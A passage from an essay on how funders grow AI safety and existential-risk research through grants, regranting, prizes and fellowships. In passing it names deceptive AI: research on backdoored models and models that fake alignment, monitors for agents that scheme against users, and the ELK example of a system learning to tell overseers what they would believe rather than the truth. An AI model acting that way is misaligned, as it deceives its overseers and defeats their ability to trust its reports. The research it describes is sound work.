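On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on how many papers a pair wrote together, but the results varied with how much the two people's clinical areas overlapped. About 86% of pairs had no overlap, and for them talking made no meaningful difference. Pairs in exactly the same area who talked wrote about one paper fewer together than they would have otherwise. Pairs with partial overlap, such as a neurologist and someone whose proposal combined neurology with the study of hormones, wrote about 1.2 more if they talked.

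Lane and colleagues conclude that people collaborate best when they have some things in common but not everything. This conclusion, which would appeal to anyone who wants to connect disciplines, rests on the smallest group in the study. Only 1.9% of pairs overlapped partially, which is about 300 pairs, of whom perhaps 80 shared a room. The interval around the extra 1.2 papers runs from a slight loss to a gain of more than two and a half. People in the same area applied together more often after meeting but later published together less. Lane and colleagues suggest that similar people can start something more quickly, while partnerships between different people take longer to produce results, but chance could also explain some of the reversal.

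Talking did help some scientists learn from each other. Medical librarians tag each paper with standard keywords, so Lane and colleagues could see when one scientist started publishing on topics that had previously appeared only in the other's work. Among pairs with a moderate number of keywords in common, talking nearly doubled the share of later keywords picked up from the other scientist, from 4.1% to 7.7%, or about six new terms per scientist. A funder that counts only joint papers would miss this learning, since it can happen without the two scientists writing a paper together.

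*A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* describes a more ambitious design, the five-day "Innovation Lab" for early-career medical researchers. Mentors from several disciplines ask questions during the week and review the teams' proposals at the end. Five days give participants time to discover that they disagree about what a word means, which a 90-minute poster session may not.

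*Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at the University of Florida. The team mapped who had published or won grants together, then randomly chose some research communities for treatment. In each, they offered money to one pair who hadn't worked together for three years and whose partnership would do most to bring the rest of the community closer. A funder of existential risk research could copy this quite easily. Jehn and colleagues' map of the literature shows which clusters rarely cite the same work, and a few grants could go to pairs that would connect two of them.

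### Calls for several disciplines

The most ambitious recent attempt to attract other disciplines is the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from public, philanthropic and company funders. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one in 13 applications succeeded, compared with roughly one in eight in 2015. The winners work in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

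At £15 million, the fund already mattered to a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. (Coefficient's own, higher figure covers technical AI safety as a whole. Transformer, a news site, also discloses that Open Philanthropy was its main funder.)

To attract outsiders, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into questions framed for particular disciplines and advises readers to skip to their own. The section for economists treats alignment as a game in which a person wants an AI system to do something but can't fully observe what it is capable of. Economists have spent decades on similar problems between employers and workers, or regulators and companies, so one who would never have answered a call for "alignment research" could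 recognise this as a problem she already knows how to approach.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to apply these tools to the rules around AI systems. Among other things, they will study what happens if designers can choose what a system remembers and forgets, which nobody can do with a human employee. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method that Silverstein helped develop and that should make it easier to predict what kind of model training produces. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* describes grants to Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, who will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. John Duchi, who works in statistics and electrical engineering, leads that project.

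The relabelling worry applies to some of this work. Silverstein's training method existed before the grant, so the project could be seen as ordinary optimisation research with a safety paragraph added. But the plan includes testing whether the method can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards aligned ones. Researchers who didn't care about alignment would have little reason to run that test, so its inclusion is a fairly good sign that the interest in safety is real.

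The grants did more to bring in disciplines than to introduce people to each other. Bergemann and Morris, for example, had already been writing papers together for about two decades. UK AISI highlights mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, most of which share a mathematical language. That makes collaboration easier, but it leaves out lawyers and officials. Bergemann and Morris hope to give policymakers useful tools, but they have no policymaker on their team.

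It is also unclear how long the newcomers will stay. The government promised a second round, which AISI expected to open in summer 2026. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely this year, though other academic grants should follow. An economist who spent the spring preparing a proposal may return to her previous topic. There are some signs of persistence, however. Ganguli had already received money from Open Philanthropy's 2022 technical call, which shared $16.6 million among projects on modern AI systems, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*.

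An earlier AISI programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, came closer to mixing researchers with practitioners. It dealt with the effects of AI on hospitals, courts, transport and other parts of society. One of its aims, according to UK AISI's *Grants*, was to encourage partnerships between researchers, policymakers and industry. More than 150 reviewers reduced over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000. Seven of the 20 teams listed in UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* have leaders from more than one organisation. King's College London worked with two robotics and shipping companies on training for people who operate AI-driven machines. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang studied how an AI system should choose between two options when neither is better but they aren't equal either. Much of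 this work is not closely related to existential risk, which probably made the partnerships easier, because a hospital has a clear reason to join a project on medical AI but no obvious reason to join one on superintelligence.

AISI's Challenge Fund, which also offers up to £200,000 per project, tries to prevent relabelling through its terms. Applicants must propose research that wouldn't otherwise happen, which is easy to claim, and AISI normally pays them monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones. Paying in instalments gives the funder real control and protects it against broken promises like Cornell's to Ford, but a small non-profit may struggle to pay salaries while it waits for the money. Open Philanthropy had learned of a similar problem from the 2015 grants, which the institute had to issue as a series of one-year awards. Grantees found it hard to plan and hire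 when their universities could see only a year of funding.

Coefficient Giving has mostly kept the disciplines apart. In early 2025 it opened a call for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million in five months, or more if the proposals were good enough. Applicants first submitted only 300 words, and Coefficient Giving encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply. The effort of applying had been one of the problems in 2015, and this reduced it. But the call was defined by 21 research areas, such as hidden "backdoors" in models and models that only pretend to be aligned. It was meant for newcomers from elsewhere in machine learning, and a lawyer would have had trouble finding a suitable area. The call probably accounts for part of the sharp rise in Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants that year.

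A separate call for people working on policy closed in January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*. It covered research, training and other work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Separate calls allow specialists to judge each proposal. But someone like Ruth, the machine learning postdoc who wants to redesign her tests with a law professor, has to choose between the technical and policy calls before she can apply, and her reviewers may understand only half of her proposal.

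A shared funder doesn't solve this either. The AI Safety Fund, run by an association of leading AI companies, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients after issuing several requests for proposals at once. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, and another, the California Institute of Technology, is building a detector for dangerous proteins designed to escape notice. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* presents the recipients as one cohort, but they could easily do all their work without meeting.

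A call can also start from a question instead of a discipline. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safer. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the foundation invites "researchers, writers, builders and conveners" to apply and expects most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. A good answer might involve computer chip supply, methods for verifying a treaty and knowledge of how a particular foreign ministry works. If the Harvard results carry over to this field, giving everyone the same problem should do more for collaboration than a general appeal to be interdisciplinary. Applications closed on 23 October, so it is too early to know who will receive the money.

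### Panels and trusted individuals

In delegated giving, also called regranting, a donor lets trusted individuals choose the recipients. The FTX Future Fund used it on a large scale in 2022. Regranting is usually faster than review by a panel, and an individual can fund an unusual idea without persuading colleagues.

Open calls depend on individual reviewers more than they appear to. In 2015 Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a founder of Anthropic, sat on the institute's review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believes that these four would probably have been rejected in the first round without him. More than a tenth of the grants in an open competition may therefore have depended on one reviewer.

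Individual grantmakers also have limited time and knowledge. The blogger Scott Alexander, who runs an annual grants programme with the help of evaluators and other funders, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says he turned down many good ideas because he couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, had complicated conflicts of interest or didn't have the money. The success rate of about 6% is no better than the Alignment Project's, so delegated giving doesn't necessarily improve applicants' chances.

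The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly on behalf of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has developed a compromise called the S-process. A small group of recommenders reads the applications. For each project, a recommender states how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall, rather than giving a score. The recommenders discuss their views and can revise them. A computer program then gives each recommender a share of the budget and lets them take turns spending small amounts.

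On each turn, recommender *i* gives the next amount to the project *j* with the highest value of

v<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>)

where x<sub>j</sub> is the money project *j* has already received from everybody, and v<sub>ij</sub> is what recommender *i* thinks the next dollar would achieve there. The value falls as x<sub>j</sub> rises, so recommenders move on once a project has enough. The donor can decide how much weight each recommender gets and makes the final decision.

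Suppose Mei, a machine learning researcher, and Tom, a lawyer, are recommenders with $400,000 between them and three applicants. The applicants are a laboratory that wants to build better tests of AI models, a group of lawyers drafting rules on liability, and Ruth, with her joint project. To keep the example short, Mei and Tom spend $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much each of them values every further $100,000.

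| | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei on the laboratory | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Mei on the lawyers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mei on Ruth | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tom on the laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom on the lawyers | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Tom on Ruth | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Mei goes first and gives the laboratory $100,000, a grant she values at 10. Tom gives the lawyers $100,000, which he values at 8. On her second turn, Mei chooses another $100,000 for the laboratory, worth 6 to her, over a first $100,000 for Ruth, worth 5. Tom chooses a first grant to Ruth, worth 6 to him, over a second grant to the lawyers, worth 3. The laboratory ends up with $200,000, and the lawyers and Ruth get $100,000 each. The result would be the same if Tom went first.

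A panel that averaged the two opinions would spend the money differently. Ruth's first $100,000 has the highest average, at 5.5, followed by the laboratory's first at 5, Ruth's second at 4.5 and the lawyers' first at 4. The panel would therefore give Ruth $200,000, and the laboratory and the lawyers $100,000 each.

The S-process favours a project that one person loves over a project that everybody quite likes. This is probably an advantage for unusual research, because averaging a panel's scores tends to put projects that half the panel doesn't understand at a disadvantage. The process also doesn't need Mei's 10 to mean the same as Tom's, since each of them compares only their own numbers. But cross-disciplinary projects are often everybody's second choice. Mei may find Ruth's tests less clever than the laboratory's, and Tom may find her legal work less original than the lawyers'. The fund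 could correct for this by choosing a recommender who has worked in both fields and might put Ruth first.

Recommenders can also be tempted to understate how much they value a project so that someone else funds it. If Tom expects Mei to pay for Ruth, he may say that he values Ruth's first $100,000 at only 2, hoping to save his own money for the lawyers. But Mei still prefers the laboratory on her second turn and Tom's money goes to the lawyers, so Ruth gets nothing, even though both recommenders thought her project was worth funding. By Tom's true values, his money produces a gain of 3 instead of 6. Recommenders are less likely to make this mistake if they talk beforehand and are honest with each other.

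Any donor who relies on an intermediary faces a related problem, because an intermediary that wants a larger budget has little reason to dwell on the weaknesses of its applicants. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute was both Open Philanthropy's partner in choosing projects and an organisation asking it for money. The institute polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. When Open Philanthropy read the proposals itself, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. It didn't accuse anyone of dishonesty, and it remained happy with the final choices.

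Delegated giving could soon matter more. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving invited people to start or expand funds that would distribute other donors' money, with $200,000 to $10 million for new funds and $10 million to more than $50 million for those ready to grow. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) explains that billions of dollars in new philanthropy may be coming and that people need to be ready to spend it well. The call covers global health and wellbeing, not existential risk. For AI safety, Coefficient is instead seeking founders of ambitious new initiatives through *Project Tailwind*.

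Adding recommenders spreads decisions across more people, but the money may still come from much the same sources. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, both have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether such a loss would matter much, since safety funding might be less urgent if AI had stalled. Even so, a grantee in the second year of a three-year project would still have salaries to pay.

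## Prizes: recognition and contests

People receive prize money after they do the work, if at all, so a prize has to influence them by giving them something to hope for or by drawing their attention.

A sponsor can use a contest, but not a recognition prize, to ask for work on a specific question. The answers may come from people the sponsor has never heard of, which is attractive for a small field with few contacts elsewhere. A grantmaker who knows no economists, for example, can publish a question about AI and see how economists answer it.

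Sponsors have come to prefer contests. Contests' share of the money in large prizes rose from 3% before 1991 to 78% between 1991 and 2007, according to a McKinsey analysis cited in Rethink Priorities' *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Yet the review found better evidence for recognition prizes, mostly because of one large study. Even Challenge Works (2026), which runs contests, says the evidence that they cause innovation is still emerging.

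### What happens to a topic after a prize

In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They counted a topic as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it, which gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

Committees tend to reward subjects that are already growing, so a simple comparison with other topics would overstate the prize's effect. Jin and colleagues therefore matched each prizewinning topic with five topics from the same discipline that hadn't won. In each of the ten years before the prize, the matches had to have grown at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the winner's on six measures: papers, citations, citations of the topic's leading scientists, scientists who kept publishing on it, new entrants, and stars from the wider discipline.

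They then used a difference-in-differences comparison, which asks whether the gap between two groups changes after an event. For each measure, the gap is

Δ<sub>t</sub> = ln(Y<sub>t</sub>) − ln(Ỹ<sub>t</sub>)

where Y<sub>t</sub> is the prizewinning topic's figure *t* years after the prize and Ỹ<sub>t</sub> is the average for its five matches. The matching keeps the gap near zero before the prize. Ten years afterwards it was 0.335 for papers, and since e<sup>0.335</sup> is about 1.40, prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matches. They also had 33% more citations, 37% more new entrants and 47% more stars. Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time.

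The topics also retained 55% more scientists. This figure compares the number of people who continue to publish on a topic, not the share who stay, so it rises when more people enter even if that share is the same.

Jin and colleagues don't claim that prizes caused the growth. Their matching makes it unlikely that the winning topics were already growing faster, but an expert committee knows things that don't appear in publication counts, such as that a new method has just begun to work. If committees are good at spotting this, many of the topics would have grown quickly without a prize. Also, 40% of prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches. Extra grant money doesn't seem to explain the growth. Among 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health, that funding stayed flat after the prize, though other funders may have behaved differently.

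Growth was also larger after prizes for recent work, prizes with money attached and prizes specific to one discipline, meaning that at least 85% of the winners came from it. The association was strongest for recent work. In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon*, Brian Uzzi suggested that a prize for a new result makes people expect a boom, while a prize for something ten years old may lead them to think that the best opportunities have gone.

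The association is stronger for discipline-specific prizes, so an existential risk prize that goes to a virologist one year and a philosopher the next may not have the same effect. The difference makes sense if scientists care most about honours that their own department recognises. A funder might do better to pay for a safety prize at a machine learning conference and a biosecurity prize at a microbiology society, although neither would introduce the microbiologists to the machine learning researchers.

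Topics that grew more attracted newcomers from somewhat more varied backgrounds. When a topic had reached about four and a half times the size of the topics it was matched with, the newcomers' earlier work was 11.6% more diverse.

A prize can also reduce citations to other people who work on subjects close to the winner's. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018) found this effect in *Status Spillovers*, except in neglected areas, where the extra attention made up for the loss. Most existential risk research is probably still neglected enough to avoid this loss.

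### The Future of Life Award

The field's best-known recognition prize, given by the Future of Life Institute, has almost none of the features associated with the growth of research communities. The first award, in 2017, went to Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. Arkhipov had died in 1998, so his family received the $50,000. The 2022 award went to eight people who discovered nuclear winter or made it widely known, including the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks, the astronomer Carl Sagan, and Jeannie Peterson, the editor who had commissioned Crutzen and Birks's paper. In 2024 the institute honoured Batya Friedman, James Moor and Steve Omohundro for early work on computer ethics and AI safety.

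The Future of Life Award comes with money, but it mostly rewards old work and isn't tied to a discipline. Some of what it honors, such as Arkhipov's decision, isn't research that others could continue. The award is more likely to affect how the public sees existential risk than what scientists work on, though nobody seems to have measured either effect. Researchers could test the effect on science by comparing the number of papers on nuclear winter after 2022, when the award recognized work on it, with the number on similar topics. But Russia invaded Ukraine that year, which must also have increased interest in nuclear war.

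Prizes are expensive to publicise. Rethink Priorities concludes that prestige usually motivates people more than cash, and cites an estimate that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 a year to run properly. A field can also gain prestige from people who earned recognition elsewhere. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour. News that he was leaving for OpenAI followed about a week later, and he called AI safety the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. His move may draw more attention from mathematicians than any award the safety field could create.

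### Two hundred answers to one puzzle

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then made up of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, opened a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge". The standard example of the problem is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The system's internal calculations may register the theft, but if people reward answers that look right to them, the system may learn to say whatever they would believe from watching the video. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report the theft.

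*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from Christiano and Xu's Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered $5,000 to $50,000 for each good idea. ARC had published a list of situations in which earlier methods failed, and a proposal won at least $5,000 if it did not fail in any of them. The rule was unusually clear for a problem that nobody knew how to solve. ARC judged the entries itself and offered entrants brief feedback on rough outlines.

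The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 30 proposals from 25 people for its ELK contest by mid-January, and eight of those people shared $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all, and nobody won more than $20,000. ARC says in *ELK prize results* that it had already considered most of the approaches and had underestimated how similar they would be. Sixteen of the winning entries were versions of the same idea, rewarding the system for answers that are useful to a second AI.

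ARC ran the ELK contest mostly to find people it might hire, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). Sixteen people who arrive at the same decent idea are all potential hires, though their entries would be a poor return on $274,000 if ARC had mainly wanted new ideas.

Some of the winners came from fields far from AI safety. Sam Marks was a doctoral student in number theory at Harvard. He has since moved into research on the inner workings of language models, according to his page, *Samuel Marks*. Adam Jermyn modelled stars at the Flatiron Institute in New York until 2022, then became an independent AI safety researcher (dates from the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*). He later joined Anthropic, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD*. None of these biographies attributes these career changes to the contest, and anyone willing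 to spend evenings on ARC's puzzle was probably already interested in AI safety.

Other winners were already known in the community. Victoria Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Karnofsky came from outside machine learning and had next to no formal technical education, but he was one of the two heads of Open Philanthropy and had spent a lot of time discussing AI with Christiano.

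The contest gave entrants little reason to meet each other. They sent their proposals to ARC, which didn't publish all of them, and one reader had to ask whether the proposals were available anywhere. Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer entered jointly and wrote a paper together later that year, but they had met before entering.

In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, David Dalrymple explains how he shared credit for his $5,000 prize with another entrant, Scott Viteri. Dalrymple had won for an idea he published before the contest, and he thought he would have been half as likely to have it without reading a comment by Viteri. He divided the money using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If Dalrymple comes first, each supplies half of the value. If Viteri comes first, his comment achieves nothing by itself and Dalrymple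 then supplies everything. Viteri's average is a quarter, so Dalrymple asked ARC to give him $1,250. Few contests have rules that encourage winners to share credit in this way.

### Paying for a change of mind

The FTX Future Fund announced a far larger contest that September, based on personal estimates by Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund. He thought there was a 20% chance that AI able to do essentially any human job would exist by 2043. If such AI arrived by 2070, he thought there was a 15% chance that people would lose control of it, causing extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) offered $500,000 for an argument that moved the 15% estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. Smaller prizes started at $15,000.

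The fund would judge the entries itself, because it wanted to improve its own decisions about hundreds of millions of dollars. That gave entrants reason to distrust its judgment, since it would save $1.5 million by remaining unconvinced. Beckstead and colleagues expected entrants to doubt that a funder would admit to an expensive mistake. They planned a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of short-term prediction, who could recommend extra prizes if the fund had been unreasonable.

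The large prizes also favoured dramatic claims. A careful essay that lowered the fund's 15% estimate to 11% might have been the best entry, but it couldn't have won $500,000. The fund replied that only big changes would clearly affect its grants. It never had to pick a winner, because FTX went bankrupt before the deadline and Beckstead told entrants that the prizes would probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy invited the entrants left without a contest to enter a smaller one on similar questions. It offered six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). An anonymous panel of its staff gave two-thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one-third to whether it clarified the concepts. The contest received 135 entries.

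One of the top prizes went to an essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow that took its method from economics. It argued that interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Rates weren't high enough, so markets evidently didn't expect transformative AI that soon. One reader objected that exciting news about AI might make people invest more and push rates down. A contest can start this sort of exchange between disciplines, though it didn't bring these three together, since they entered as a team.

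The choice of winners doesn't suggest that the judges shared the sponsor's views too closely, since most winners argued that the risk was lower than the sponsor believed. But the judges' own estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if human-level AI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%. An entrant who thought the true figure was 0.1% had to persuade a panel on which nobody held a similar view.

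The essays also seem to have changed few minds, although changing a judge's mind was the main criterion. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) told a reader that he wouldn't interpret them as "collectively moving our views a ton". He had wanted the best challenges to the sponsor's position, and a good challenge can be useful even if it doesn't persuade.

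In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy awarded a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and subject experts tried to persuade each other about existential risks. The tournament was not part of the contest, but Open Philanthropy called its results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

Readers complained that they learned little about the judging. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the judges liked some arguments in the winning essays much more than others but hadn't said which. He expected that nearly everyone would be unsure what to do with the essays, and that the effort would therefore be wasted. Another reader noticed that five of the six winners had written about risk and only one about when advanced AI would arrive. He would have liked to know beforehand that the judges preferred one question.

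### Imagining 2045

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest required entrants to describe a hopeful but plausible 2045 in which human-level AI had existed for at least five years. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, each entry needed a year-by-year timeline, two short stories, answers to a set of questions and an original piece of art, music or video. Few people are good at all of these, so entrants had a reason to find partners. The contest attracted 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries and offered up to $100,000 in total prize money.

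CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that second place went to a team of seven from two Cambridge research centres, including a computer scientist, a philosopher and a volcanologist. In the world they imagined, a United Nations agency checks that an AI administrator under the Antarctic ice takes many cultures' values into account. The two centres were already neighbours, so the contest probably gave colleagues a project rather than creating new ties.

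Teams had better contact with each other than in most contests. The institute set up an online chat channel and asked the public to comment on the 20 finalists. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, the contestant Jackson Wagner recommended his favourites among his rivals' entries. But the institute followed this contest with a scriptwriting one, held with a Hollywood organisation and the Writers Guild of America East, for the first episode of a television series set in a future people would want to live in (Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*). The institute was building an audience, and perhaps a circle of writers, more than a research community.

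The Future of Life Institute's later contests focused more on publicity. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) drew more than 180 entries explaining the dangers of superintelligence, and nine judges divided $70,000 among six winners. Keep The Future Human, a contest based on a 2025 essay by the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre, offers over $100,000 for digital media that spread the essay's main ideas. These contests may well reach people whom research papers would not. But the institute can learn only about publicity from a contest to promote its own argument, whereas it could learn something from the answers it received in 2022.

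### What the losers pay

Suppose Leila, a freelance policy analyst who earns $1,500 a week, had considered entering the 2023 essay contest. The essay would take her three weeks, so it would cost her $4,500 in lost income. Six of the 135 entries won prizes averaging $37,500, so the average payout per entry was about $1,670. Leila would need a 12% chance of winning to break even, nearly three times the average entrant's 4.4% chance.

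That calculation assumes that she doesn't mind risk. Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, says that people are not and should not be neutral about risk to their own finances, and that many can't afford to work unpaid while they wait for a result. One common way to allow for this is to assume that every doubling of Leila's savings is worth the same to her. If she has savings W, the essay costs c and the prize is V, she should enter only if her chance of winning is at least

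p = ln(W / (W − c)) ÷ ln((W − c + V) / (W − c))

An entrant with $10,000 in savings needs a 29% chance of winning. Someone with $200,000 who loses the same income needs only 13%, so the contest favours people with more savings.

Wildeford suggests bigger prizes, start-up money for promising entrants, payments at intermediate stages and lots of small prizes. If the sponsor liked Leila's outline and advanced her $3,000 in start-up money, she would need only a 10% chance of winning to make entering worthwhile. Small prizes wouldn't help her. Dividing the $225,000 into 45 prizes of $5,000 would give the average entrant a one in three chance, but Leila would need a 92% chance, because $5,000 barely covers what she gives up to enter. Small prizes suit questions that take a few evenings, as ARC's contest did for some entrants. More than a quarter of the proposals in that contest earned something.

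Entrants who don't win can together spend a lot of time on a contest. In a comment on Wildeford's notes, Erich Grunewald estimated that another Open Philanthropy contest, with 143 entries at about 27 hours each, took roughly two years of full-time work, including the judging. Others replied that two years wasn't much for such an important question, and that 143 people would think of more than one person could in two years. Some entrants would otherwise have spent the time on something less useful.

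Rethink Priorities summarises a broader case against contests by the economic historian Zorina Khan. She argues that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, sponsors never paid out most of the prizes they offered, judges were often arbitrary, and society lost whatever the losers had invested. She generally prefers patents and markets. Rethink Priorities replies that losers learn things and can often use their work elsewhere, and that markets don't reward every useful invention. Markets don't reward anyone for preventing human extinction, so patents are a weak alternative here. Grants are a better one, because unsuccessful applicants lose the weeks it takes to write a proposal rather than the months it takes to carry it out.

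Wildeford also warns that sponsors think they have explained what they want when they haven't. One commenter instead wanted criteria to be as vague as possible, so that people would write down their most interesting ideas rather than change them to fit. Vague criteria seem fine for someone who already has an idea to submit, but they make it hard for Leila to estimate her chances before she turns down three weeks of work. Even when criteria are clear, judges need to apply them consistently, and ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of its contest.

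Keeping contest entries private may attract more newcomers, but it stops them from reading each other's work. A commenter said she had entered one private contest but, as far as she could remember, no public ones, because a poor public entry might damage her reputation.

### A race in the desert

The strongest evidence that a contest can connect disciplines comes from the 2005 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Rethink Priorities describes a dissertation by Sigurdson that followed more than 1,600 scientists, including both participants and similar scientists who hadn't taken part. Over the next ten years, the number of different coauthors participants had each year rose by 31% compared with non-participants. Participants were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. The comparison can't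 rule out that people who enter such contests also form connections more easily, but it is far better evidence than any existential risk contest has produced.

The task probably explains much of the difference. A driverless vehicle needs people who understand cameras, engines and software to make their parts work together, while one person can write an essay on the probability of catastrophe. Such races are expensive for the entrants, though. One estimate from 2004, the year of DARPA's first Grand Challenge, put their spending at 50 times the prize, so a funder who copied the format would have to pay many of the teams' costs.

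An existential risk contest could set a task of the same kind, such as designing a test that detects hidden abilities in an AI model and that a regulator could legally require a company to run. Ruth, the machine learning postdoc, would need her law professor's help to win.

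## What is known about fellowships' effects on who joins and who works together

MATS makes about one offer for every 18 applicants, and its mentors choose the people they think will do the best research. Even if most of those people later work on AI safety, that doesn't show whether the fellowship changed their careers or the mentors picked people who were already heading into the field. Jin and colleagues had to search for topics to compare with their prizewinning ones, but fellowships can look for similar people among the hundreds of applicants they turn away, whose applications they have already read. Hardly any programme in this field seems to have published what those applicants went on to do.

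Open courses also have this selection problem, although they screen applicants less. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, has pointed out that people who sign up tend to care about the subject already. Someone willing to spend several evenings reading about the dangers of AI had probably heard of them before finding BlueDot.

### A thousand careers, or ten

How much credit BlueDot deserves for its nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety roles depends on what they would have done without the course:

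| Chance of joining anyway | Rise due to the course | Careers credited to the course |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 percentage point | 10 |
| 90% | 10 percentage points | 100 |
| 60% | 40 percentage points | 400 |

BlueDot would see the same thousand alumni in all three cases, so its own records can't show which row is right.

80,000 Hours uses something like the middle row when it credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. But it applies the 10% only to people who did join. When BlueDot runs a course it doesn't know who they will be, so it is more natural to ask how much the course raises the chances of everybody who takes it:

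extra careers = n(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)

BlueDot's course has reached about 7,000 people, and about 14% of them joined the field. Saying that the course made people "10% more likely" to join could mean that it produced about 90 careers or 700. If it raised everyone's chance by 10 percentage points, from 4% without the course to 14% with it, it produced 700. If it raised everyone's chance by 10% in relative terms, from 13% to 14.3%, it produced about 90. It can't have raised everyone's chance by 40 points, since only 14% joined.

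An extra applicant isn't always an extra researcher. If a BlueDot graduate gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the field is no bigger. Suppose the course brought in 100 extra people, and a third of them took jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone clearly worse. The field then gained about 33 people's work. This correction probably matters most for junior research posts, which have many applicants, and least for research managers and other people who run things. An evaluator could estimate it by asking each employer who else was on the final shortlist and what the employer would have done without the person hired.

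Accounting for timing has the opposite effect. If the course leads someone to join two years earlier than they otherwise would have, it adds two years of work that the simple calculation ignores. 80,000 Hours mentions other adjustments, for alumni who will join later, alumni who will leave the field, and the facilitators' contribution, but still considers 100 a reasonable approximation. That may be right, but the approximation depends on a number nobody has measured.

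### What alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment (49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers).

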